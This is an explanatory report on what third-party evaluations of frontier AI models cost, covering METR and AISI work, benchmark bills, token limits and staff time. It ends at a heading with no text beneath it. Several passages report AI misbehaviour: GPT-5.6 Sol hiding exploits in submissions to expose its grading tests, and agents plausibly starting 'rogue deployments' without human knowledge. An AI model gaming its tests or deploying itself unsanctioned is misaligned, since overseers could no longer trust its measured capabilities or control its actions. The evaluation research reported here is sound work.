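# What it costs to have a frontier AI model evaluated by a third party, and how many models a budget can cover

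## What one evaluation of a frontier model consists of

In a third-party evaluation, an organization other than the company that built an AI model tests it. Most of the interest is in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release. Outsiders then test some of these models, either to check the company's results or to look for dangers with their own methods.

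Some of these outsiders are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems, in fields including cyberattack, chemistry and biology. Others are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US group that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed in 2022. METR tests what models can do without a person carrying out each step, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, runs models on standard tests and publishes the scores. University groups write many of those tests and run models on them too.

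There is no price list for third-party evaluations. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and AISI is part of the British government. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, lists "sustainable funding models" among the things the field still has to develop. Anyone planning an oversight agency has to estimate how many models its yearly budget will cover, while developers release models on their own timetable. That estimate requires a cost per model, which depends on what the evaluator does with the model.

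### Three depths of work

People use the word "evaluation" for jobs of very different sizes. The smallest is a benchmark pass. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers, usually an automatic one, and a benchmark pass runs one model through the whole set once. For a public benchmark and a model already on sale, an evaluator needs little more than an account with the developer. The result is a score that others can compare with other models' scores, but it may not show how dangerous the model is. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a pathogen knowledge test, which may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

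To assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release, the evaluator names the threats, picks or builds tests for them, gets access to the model before the public does, and judges the risk. Besides question sets, AISI uses attacks by human experts on a model's safeguards and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, and judged it a low-risk, incremental step with regard to two threats, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication" (roughly, a model copying itself and running outside human control). METR supported this judgement by measuring the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range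 of 75 to 350 minutes.

Effort varies a good deal even among evaluations of this depth. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. METR called the result preliminary (METR, 2026).

A company-level assessment is a periodic review of a developer's models, its internal use of them and its safeguards. It is not tied to a particular release and can cover models the public never sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. No benchmark score could support that conclusion, because it depends on how closely each company monitors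 its own systems.

Company-level work also varies in depth. In autumn 2026 METR published two reviews of sections of the same Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. With that access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

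A budget can fall short if the planner confuses these kinds of evaluation. For example, a planner who promises a legislature pre-release assessments at the price of a benchmark pass will run out of money before completing them.

### Tokens, agents and runs

Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, which is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. For Opus 5.5, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Text that will be reused can be stored in a cache for $5 per million tokens, and reading it again then costs only $0.20 per million.

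The discount matters because many of the tests use agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and instructions. A run is one attempt by one model at one task.

Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a small experiment by the news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at each fault, or 15 runs per model. Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine runs, and its 15 runs cost about $29, or $1.93 each. Claude Fable 5.2, a more expensive Anthropic model, succeeded in ten, and its 15 runs cost about $89, or $5.93 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in only four,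 but its 15 runs cost roughly a dollar in total.

A hypothetical run at the Opus 5.5 prices shows how the $1.93 might be spent. The agent takes 70 steps, and at each step the scaffold sends the model the whole record of the work so far. The record grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, so it averages 50,000.

- Storing the record: 100,000 tokens at $5 per million = $0.50
- Re-reading it: 70 steps × 50,000 tokens = 3.5 million tokens at $0.20 per million = $0.70
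- Writing: 40,000 tokens at $20 per million = $0.80

The total is $2.00, and about 96% of the tokens come from the agent re-reading its record. If the record grew at the same pace, a run with twice as many steps would cost $5.40 rather than $4.00, because the agent would re-read a longer record more times.

Evaluators therefore set limits. One is a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one run. A budget of 2 million tokens would cut off the invented run a little after its fiftieth step, even if the agent was close to a solution. VentureBeat used a cruder limit of 70 tool uses per run. When it raised the limit to 100, Opus 5.5 passed ten of 15 runs instead of nine, and the bill rose from about $29 to about $33. The extra pass could easily be luck, but a limit can affect both the bill and the score.

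### From access agreement to published report

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows where the other costs come in. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published post. An evaluator spends staff time on terms like these before running any tests, and the terms vary. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from October 2026, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic alone, each with its own rules on what the evaluator may see and publish.

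OpenAI then gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), both through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI added a setup guide for its own scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. An evaluator has to protect this sort of access, and the cost of doing so does not depend much on how many models it tests that year. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and used it heavily, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) found no sign that they had reached sensitive information, but it increased its security spending.

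The computing bill arises at the next stage, when the model attempts the tasks. METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks that it already had. Writing those tasks and measuring how long they take skilled people (a human baseline) also cost money, which is easy to leave out of a budget because it was spent before GPT-5.6 Sol existed. The software that launches and records the runs was another earlier expense, but a new agency may be able to get this software for free, because METR (2026) has released its platform, Hawk, as open source for use by others, including at least one government unit.

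The model cheated more often during the runs than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one case, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests used to grade it. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

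Staff had to look at what the model had done and decide how to treat the cheating, which more runs of the same tasks would not have settled. A computing estimate leaves out this work entirely. AI can do some of the review, but this uses more tokens. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating that way, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" to make sure that the measurements were not misleading.

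For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. When a test suite can no longer measure the newest model, someone also has to pay for new tests for the next one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Building tests therefore looks more like a recurring expense than a single purchase.

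The last stage was review and publication, which also took staff time. METR said it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request. It also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR's post gives no figures for the money, tokens or staff hours that any of these stages took.

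### The cost identity

The cost of evaluation can mean three things. Marginal cost is the cost of assessing one more model when the tests, staff and facilities already exist. Fixed cost is what the evaluator pays regardless of how many models it assesses, such as the cost of building tests and secure facilities. Fully loaded cost is the evaluator's total spending divided by the number of models it assesses.

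A simple identity ties them together:

**cost per model = (tasks × runs per task × average cost per run) + (staff weeks × cost per staff week) + (fixed costs ÷ models assessed)**

The first two terms, computing and staff time, make up the marginal cost. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, that an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, five runs each, at $20 a run. Computing then costs $10,000. Twenty staff weeks at $5,000 each add $100,000, so the marginal cost is $110,000. If fixed costs are $2 million a year and the evaluator assesses ten models, fixed costs add $200,000 per model, for a total of $310,000 each. If it assesses only five, the fixed share doubles to $400,000 and the total rises to $510,000 each, although the work on each model is the same.

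The fully loaded cost taken from an organisation's accounts will usually not match the identity. The accounts include work other than model evaluation, which raises the figure. METR, for example, also does general research, and in 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens, which lowers the figure because part of the computing cost does not appear in METR's accounts. A government agency that had to buy its tokens would have to pay that part itself.

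The terms of the identity are very unevenly documented:

| Term | What evaluators publish | What a planner must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Often the number, as with METR's five for Opus 5.5 | How many a new agency would need |
| Runs per task | Sometimes; AISI's default is 10 | The number for other evaluators |
| Average cost per run | Figures for benchmarks and small tests | The figure for pre-release assessments |
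| Staff weeks | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Cost per staff week | Salaries, in some cases | Overheads on top of pay |
| Fixed costs | Total budgets or accounts, for some bodies | The share that goes to tests and security |
| Models assessed | Lists and totals | What to count as one model |

The computing cost is the easiest to estimate. AISI's chemistry and biology question sets each contain more than 280 questions, so asking each question ten times produces over 2,800 answers per set. Anyone with a price list can roughly estimate what those answers cost.

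The biggest gap in the available figures is the number of staff weeks an evaluation takes, and qualified staff are expensive and hard to find. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and hold no equity in the company. The Frontier Model Forum says it is rare for people to combine deep AI knowledge with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. Barnes has complained that METR struggles to hire enough researchers even when it has the money. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, which gives a headcount for one company-level arrangement but not the number of weeks.

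Even the number of models assessed is somewhat hard to count. METR's public list has 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, including three on Chinese models evaluated without the developers' involvement. But several reports cover two or more models, and the list leaves out the company-level exercises. There is also a real dispute over whether the model is the right unit.

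## What it costs to run published benchmarks on one model

Most of the evidence on the computing term of the cost identity comes from research groups that release a benchmark and report what they spent running models on it. In the 2026 accounts, running one frontier model cost between about $35, for a small set of finance tasks, and about $14,000, for a large set of mathematical proofs. The accounts are hard to compare because some give one total for many models, others give a price per task, and at least one uses a method of pricing tokens that probably makes the bill look several times too big.

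### Question sets

The oldest detailed account of these costs is for HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested 30 models on 42 "scenarios", such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a passage. The models answered each question directly, without tools.

The API fees ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's large model J1-Jumbo, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website. The low figure may not cover the whole suite, since code-cushman-001 was a model for writing code. The open models, whose files anyone can download, had no API fee, but each took 540 to 4,200 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The article puts the total cost at roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model. The researchers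 left every commercial model out of some follow-up experiments on the wording of prompts because of the expense.

*MedHELM* (2025) applies the same idea to medicine, with 35 benchmarks. It estimates costs of $805 for GPT-4o mini, $1,806 for DeepSeek R1, and $11,739 for nine models together, or about $1,300 per model on average. The total includes fees for a "jury" of other models that graded the answers, and it is an upper bound because the calculation assumes every answer was as long as the rules allowed.

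Question sets are the easiest benchmarks to shrink. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Perlitz and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models from HELM with a hundredth, or even a two-hundredth, of the computing. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction the article reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5. A government tester would probably benefit less from these reductions, because it usually wants to know whether one model can do a particular dangerous thing, and a subset that ranks 30 models correctly may contain very few of the relevant questions.

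### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Agents usually cost more to test than models that only answer questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project based at Princeton, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

- Per model: $40,000 ÷ 9 = about $4,400
- Per model and benchmark: $40,000 ÷ 81 = about $490
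- Per run: $40,000 ÷ 21,730 = about $1.84

The $490 is more than the average price of a benchmark pass because most combinations of model and benchmark involved several passes. The group tried some models at two levels of reasoning effort and ran some benchmarks with two scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counts 242 passes in a later copy of the leaderboard's records, at a total of about $46,000, or $190 per pass. That total is the same leaderboard's spending with some later runs added, so it is not the independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure that the Hugging Face article calls it.

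Costs also vary widely between benchmarks. A pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while a pass through Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out tasks on websites, averaged more than $450. The group never ran Claude Opus 4.1, its most expensive model, on Online Mind2Web because it expected to pay about $20,000, half of what the whole project cost.

So $4,400 per model is too low for an evaluator that has to test the most expensive model on every benchmark. An oversight agency will often have to do this, because it most needs to test the newest and most capable model.

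The $40,000 also doesn't include a good deal of work. Before the group built shared software for the purpose, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The group also had to throw away some results it had already paid for, because it discovered that a scaffold for TAU-bench, the customer service benchmark, contained examples from the test itself. OpenAI donated credits for its own models, and most of the scores come from a single run.

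### AutoformBench and EarthVerse

Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report a much higher cost in *AutoformBench*. Their benchmark has 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. The agent receives a theorem and an ordinary written proof, and must write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It can spend up to $200 on each task. The 3,069 runs across nine models cost a total of $125,606.

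- Per model: $125,606 ÷ 9 = about $14,000
- Per run: $125,606 ÷ 3,069 = about $41

Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $9,100 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about $4,000, so the other seven models must have averaged about $16,000.

Failed runs accounted for 61.8% of the spending. A failed run cost $57 on average and a successful one $28, because an agent that finds a proof can stop. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used the full $200. In the rest, the model quit early, although the software usually prevented it from quitting before it had spent $20. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000, nearly a quarter of the total.

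An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs to keep the hardest tasks, even though dropping them would save that money, because without tasks that current models fail, it will not notice when a later model succeeds. An evaluator running a good test of a frontier model is therefore likely to spend a lot on failed attempts.

The total is the list price of the tokens used to run each model through the tasks once. It excludes the cost of having mathematicians write and check the tasks, as well as the cost of follow-up experiments, one of which reran Claude Opus 5 on all 341 tasks with a different scaffold.

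The EarthVerse benchmark has 405 tasks about natural disasters. The agent gets a folder of material such as reports, weather records and satellite data, and has to work out what happened. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running the benchmark on ten models, from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5, and says that a frontier model costs more than $2,500.

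This is probably several times too high. Each figure equals the model's total number of tokens multiplied by a single price. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 that price is $15 per million, which is what *Every Eval Ever* (2026) gives for tokens that a Sonnet model writes. Tokens it reads cost $3 per million, and agents mostly read. In the breakdown that Cui and colleagues give for GPT-5.5, about 95% of the tokens were input. If Sonnet had the same mix, its bill would look like this:

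- Tokens: 405 tasks × 331,000 = 134 million
- Published cost: 134 million × $15 per million = $2,011
- Reading: 127.4 million × $3 per million = $382
- Writing: 6.7 million × $15 per million = $101
- Corrected cost: about $480

The mix is an assumption, and a discount for cached text would lower the cost further. If the other models' prices have the same five-to-one ratio, the three most expensive would cost about $600 to $800 each, instead of $2,500 to $3,300. But the published figures leave out the cost of running the model that graded the answers.

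Many benchmarks are much cheaper than either of these. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 finance tasks from the construction industry. Running each task five times would cost about $35 for Sonnet 4.6 and $57 for Opus 4.8, but under $3 for each of the open models. The Claude figures are estimated from the number of tokens a DeepSeek model used. In *BVB* (2026), models reconstruct videos as 3D scenes, and one of the best-scoring configurations cost about $360 for all 288 scenes.

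### When GPUs or grading dominate the bill

Some benchmarks require the agent to train AI models, so the evaluator has to rent GPUs as well as buy tokens. An oversight agency may well want such benchmarks, because automated AI research is one of the threats METR looks for.

MLE-Bench, from OpenAI, enters the agent in 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent gets 24 hours for each competition on an A10, a fairly modest GPU. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* works out the cost of one pass with OpenAI's o1-preview model:

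- GPU time: 75 competitions × 24 hours = 1,800 hours
- GPU cost: 1,800 hours × $1.50 = $2,700
- Tokens: 127.5 million read and 15 million written = about $2,800
- Total: about $5,500

Cheaper tokens would reduce only part of this cost. *LongCapHarness* (2026) prices GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, the same tokens would cost $810 ($510 for reading and $300 for writing), and the total would be about $3,500, of which GPUs would make up more than three quarters. A newer model would not use exactly the same number of tokens, but if it used the full 24 hours on each competition, the evaluator would still pay $2,700 for the GPUs.

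METR's RE-Bench has seven AI research tasks, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100 GPUs. That makes 56 to 336 GPU-hours for one pass. The Hugging Face article gives a cost of $140 to $840, based on $2.50 an hour for an H100. At the 2026 rental price of $3.85 in *LongCapHarness*, the range becomes $216 to $1,294. Neither range includes the cost of the model's tokens. The 71 attempts by human experts that METR collected for comparison are a separate expense.

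With PaperBench, also from OpenAI, grading is a real cost. The agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and another model checks its work against 8,316 criteria. The figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* are for OpenAI's o1 as the agent:

- Tokens: 20 papers × $400 = $8,000
- Grading by o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model: 20 papers × $66 = $1,320
- GPU time: 20 papers × 12 hours × $1.50 = $360

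These costs add up to $9,680, close to the article's total of about $9,500. If o1 also did the grading, the grading alone would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is twice as much as the agent's tokens. OpenAI offers a reduced version for about $4,200 that grades the agent's code without running it, so the evaluator doesn't find out whether the code reproduces the results.

Grading can cost more than everything else combined when the model under test is small. *GISTBench* (2026) tests how well a model infers people's interests from what they do online. Evaluating an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 162 H100-hours, including 108 for grading. At $3.85 an hour, that comes to $624, of which $416 was for grading. An evaluator testing a frontier model through an API would still pay for grading on top of the model's tokens. The cost estimates in *Every Eval Ever* add 60% for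 grading by a model, which seems a reasonable starting point for a planner with no better figure.

### Why one benchmark has many prices

Token prices are the most obvious reason costs vary so much. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. In *BVB*, the most expensive configuration cost about 90 times as much per scene as the cheapest.

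However, token prices are a poor guide to total cost, because models need very different amounts of work to finish the same task. All nine models in AutoformBench solved the same 129 tasks, so Arnal and colleagues could compare their costs. GPT-6 Astra has expensive tokens but needed few steps, and its median cost was 2.7 times that of the cheapest model on each task. The median for Kimi K3, an open model, was 11.4 times the cheapest, largely because it took about ten times as many steps as Astra.

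The scaffold also affects the cost, but its effect is hard to isolate. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, cost $1,577 and scored two percentage points lower. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the ninefold difference in cost is weak evidence of the scaffold's effect alone.

AutoformBench has a cleaner comparison. Opus 5 solved 211 tasks with the benchmark's own scaffold and 218 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On the 20 tasks it solved only with Claude Code, the median cost was $56 with Claude Code and $120 with the benchmark's scaffold. The typical saving is probably smaller, because the benchmark's scaffold failed on all 20 of these tasks and failures are expensive.

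Even one tool can affect the cost. When Arnal and colleagues removed the tool Gemini 3.7 Flash used to test pieces of Lean code, the model solved about as many tasks as before, but the median cost of the tasks it solved both with and without the tool rose by about 84%.

A cheaper scaffold can also lower the score, so an evaluator that chooses one to save money may underestimate the model. In EarthVerse, GPT-5.5 used about 38,000 tokens per task with a scaffold called GeoMMAgent and scored 68 out of 100. With the benchmark's own scaffold, it used about 225,000 tokens per task and scored 78.

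Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before they act. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower settings in 36 cases and found that higher effort gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. The cheaper setting can therefore be good enough, but this depends on the model. In AutoformBench, Claude Fable 5 solved exactly as many tasks at lower effort as at higher effort, and Opus 5 solved only seven fewer, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 201 to 114. In EarthVerse, GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens at high effort than at medium effort, and scored 74 instead of 63. The evaluator can't know in advance how a model will respond to the setting, so it needs at least a small trial at each one.

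There are plenty of cases in which higher spending bought nothing:

- On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% correctly. Another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.
- In EarthVerse, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $966 at the published prices and scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44 and scored 74.
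- In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test of 3D design, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 66, at about $1 per task. A Claude Opus model scored 62 at about $21. These costs cover only the final successful attempt at each task.
- In *RehearsalBench* (2026), where models plan changes to a company, Sol's plans were worth nearly as much as Astra's at about a sixth of the cost. Fable cost the most and came fourth.

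A business can take advantage of this by choosing the cheap model, but an evaluator usually has to test a particular model, and if that model is Fable, it has to pay Fable's prices. The evaluator can choose the scaffold and the effort setting, but it should be careful about choosing them on price, because a low score from a poor setup could make a dangerous model look safe. I therefore expect the cost of evaluating a new frontier model to be near the upper end of the published ranges.

 

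The figures in the table exclude staff time and the cost of writing the tasks. The costs for HELM, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Each per-model average is the published total divided by the number of models.

| Year | What was run | Cost per model | What else the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HELM, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in API fees; about $3,300 on average with GPU time | Possibly part of the suite, for the cheapest model |
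| 2024 | MLE-Bench, 75 competitions, with o1-preview | About $5,500 | Grading and repeated attempts |
| 2024 | RE-Bench, seven tasks | $140 to $840 | All tokens; human attempts |
| 2025 | *MedHELM*, 35 benchmarks | About $1,300 on average | Nothing further in computing; an upper bound |
| 2025 | PaperBench, 20 papers, with o1 | About $9,500 | Repeated attempts |
| 2025 | Nine agent benchmarks, by Kapoor and colleagues | About $4,400 on average | Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, at about $20,000; most repeats |
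| 2026 | *CFAgentBench*, 40 tasks, five runs each | $12 to $57 for Claude models | Extra tokens for reasoning; estimated from another model's use |
| 2026 | *BVB*, 288 scenes | About $360 for one top configuration | Spending after the first stage |
| 2026 | *Frontier3DBench*, 145 tasks | About $39 to $3,070 | Failed attempts |
| 2026 | EarthVerse, 405 tasks, by Cui and colleagues | $43 to $3,272; probably too high | Grading |
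| 2026 | AutoformBench, 341 tasks, by Arnal and colleagues | About $14,000 on average | Repeats and follow-up experiments |

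## How token limits and repeated runs set the size of the bill

Most of the prices in the previous section are for one run per task, under a token limit the evaluator chose. An evaluator that raises the limit or repeats the runs will pay more, sometimes ten times more, and may well reach a different conclusion about what the model can do.

### What a low token limit hides

When an agent uses up its token budget, the software stops it and the evaluator records a failure. The score therefore does not distinguish tasks the model could not do from tasks it had not yet finished. This affects long tasks most, because short ones fit inside almost any limit.

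The best evidence on this is from March 2026, when AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' cyber abilities, reported on runs of their private cyber tests with much higher limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Raising the limits had rarely mattered before, because models got stuck early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

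*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study published in June, used results from ten models on 71 cyber tasks. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and each made five runs at each task with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit, so even 50 million tokens gives only a lower bound on what the models can do.

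In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, defined as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

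The higher token limit clearly raises the horizon, but the exact figure of 14 hours is unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's researchers warned that, without the token cap, models would succeed too often for reliable horizon estimates. When a model fails very few tasks, the evaluator has little evidence of where its abilities end.

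Outside cyber the gains vary a lot. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five other benchmarks and compared scores at the usual published limit with scores at a higher one:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
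| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token limits were already high. HealthBench is the real exception, because its scores barely rose with 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it wrote, and a model giving medical advice can't check its work that way. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

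Giving an agent more tokens or a larger budget does not always improve its score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million had minimal effect on an unnamed "Model E", even though the model had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger dollar budgets raised success on Cybench, but runs that cost more did not reliably score higher on a test of defensive security work.

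The same token limit can also affect two models very differently. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million tokens per task and scored 0.75, while the open model GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million and scored 0.48. A limit of 20 million tokens per task would probably cut off many of GLM-5.3's runs and leave most of Astra's unaffected.

Evaluators often do not publish the limits they use, so a planner may have none to copy. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of evaluations on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

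### What one run costs

At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

A price per million tokens is more useful to a planner, because it works for any limit. There are two ways to get one:

- AISI's most expensive run: under $60 ÷ 50 million tokens = under $1.20 per million, if that run used the whole limit
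- A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6: about $80 ÷ 100 million = about $0.80 per million

The $80 figure is second-hand. Bowley takes it from AISI's paper on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, and cites it in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, a post on a personal blog. The post is not fully reliable on AISI's work. For example, Bowley writes that a human expert would need 14 hours for the exercise, while AISI gives 20. Still, $0.80 is consistent with AISI's own figures.

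Both prices are far below the list price of a frontier model because cached text is discounted. The hypothetical Opus 5.5 run in the first section averages $0.55 per million tokens ($2.00 ÷ 3.64 million).

Caching also makes token limits hard to compare. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each agent 100 million tokens per task and counts cached tokens in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a limit of 5 million but counts a cached token as a tenth of an uncached one, so an agent that mostly re-read its own record could use nearly 50 million tokens before reaching the limit.

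At $0.80 to $1.20 per million tokens, AISI's average run, which cost $10, used about 8 to 12 million tokens. That is roughly a fifth of the limit, presumably because many runs succeeded early. A high limit therefore costs less than it would if every run reached it, because the evaluator pays for the extra tokens only in runs long enough to use them.

For unfinished runs, each further gain costs more than the last. AISI found that success rises by about the same amount every time the token budget doubles. Raising the budget from 5 million tokens to 10 million adds $4 to $6 per unfinished run, while raising it from 50 million to 100 million adds $40 to $60 for about the same improvement.

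An expensive model raises all of these figures. Bowley says Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which would make a full run of 100 million tokens about $400, or $4 per million. He estimates that a Mythos run would cost $880, because he expects the later steps of the exercise to need more tokens. But $880 would buy 220 million tokens at that rate, more than twice the limit of 100 million that McFadyen and colleagues give for this exercise.

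### Pricing an hour of work and a week of work

AISI also looked at how many tokens a task needs. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded and compared them with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

**tokens needed = a constant × (human time)^b, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0**

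A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions.

The rule of thumb and the power law don't agree. Suppose an hour-long task takes 3 million tokens, a working week is 40 hours, and tokens cost $1 per million:

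- Hour-long task: 3 million tokens = $3
- Week-long task, b = 0.7: 3 million × 40^0.7 = about 40 million tokens = $40
- Week-long task, b = 1.0: 3 million × 40 = 120 million tokens = $120
- Week-long task, rule of thumb: at least 1 billion tokens = at least $1,000

The reason for the gap is unclear because the full analysis is still to come. The two suites probably contain few tasks that take a week or more, and the power law describes the cheapest success on each task, which is a lucky run by an efficient model. AISI mentions MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model used up to a billion tokens on software that would take an engineer weeks to write. The safer figure for budgeting is $1,000 per run, because an evaluator also pays for typical runs and failures.

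Longer tasks can raise the bill without any waste. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this increase from spending more on tasks that take a human the same amount of time. An evaluator can limit its spending per hour of human work, but it has to pay for week-long tasks to find out whether a model can do a week's work.

### What repeated runs buy

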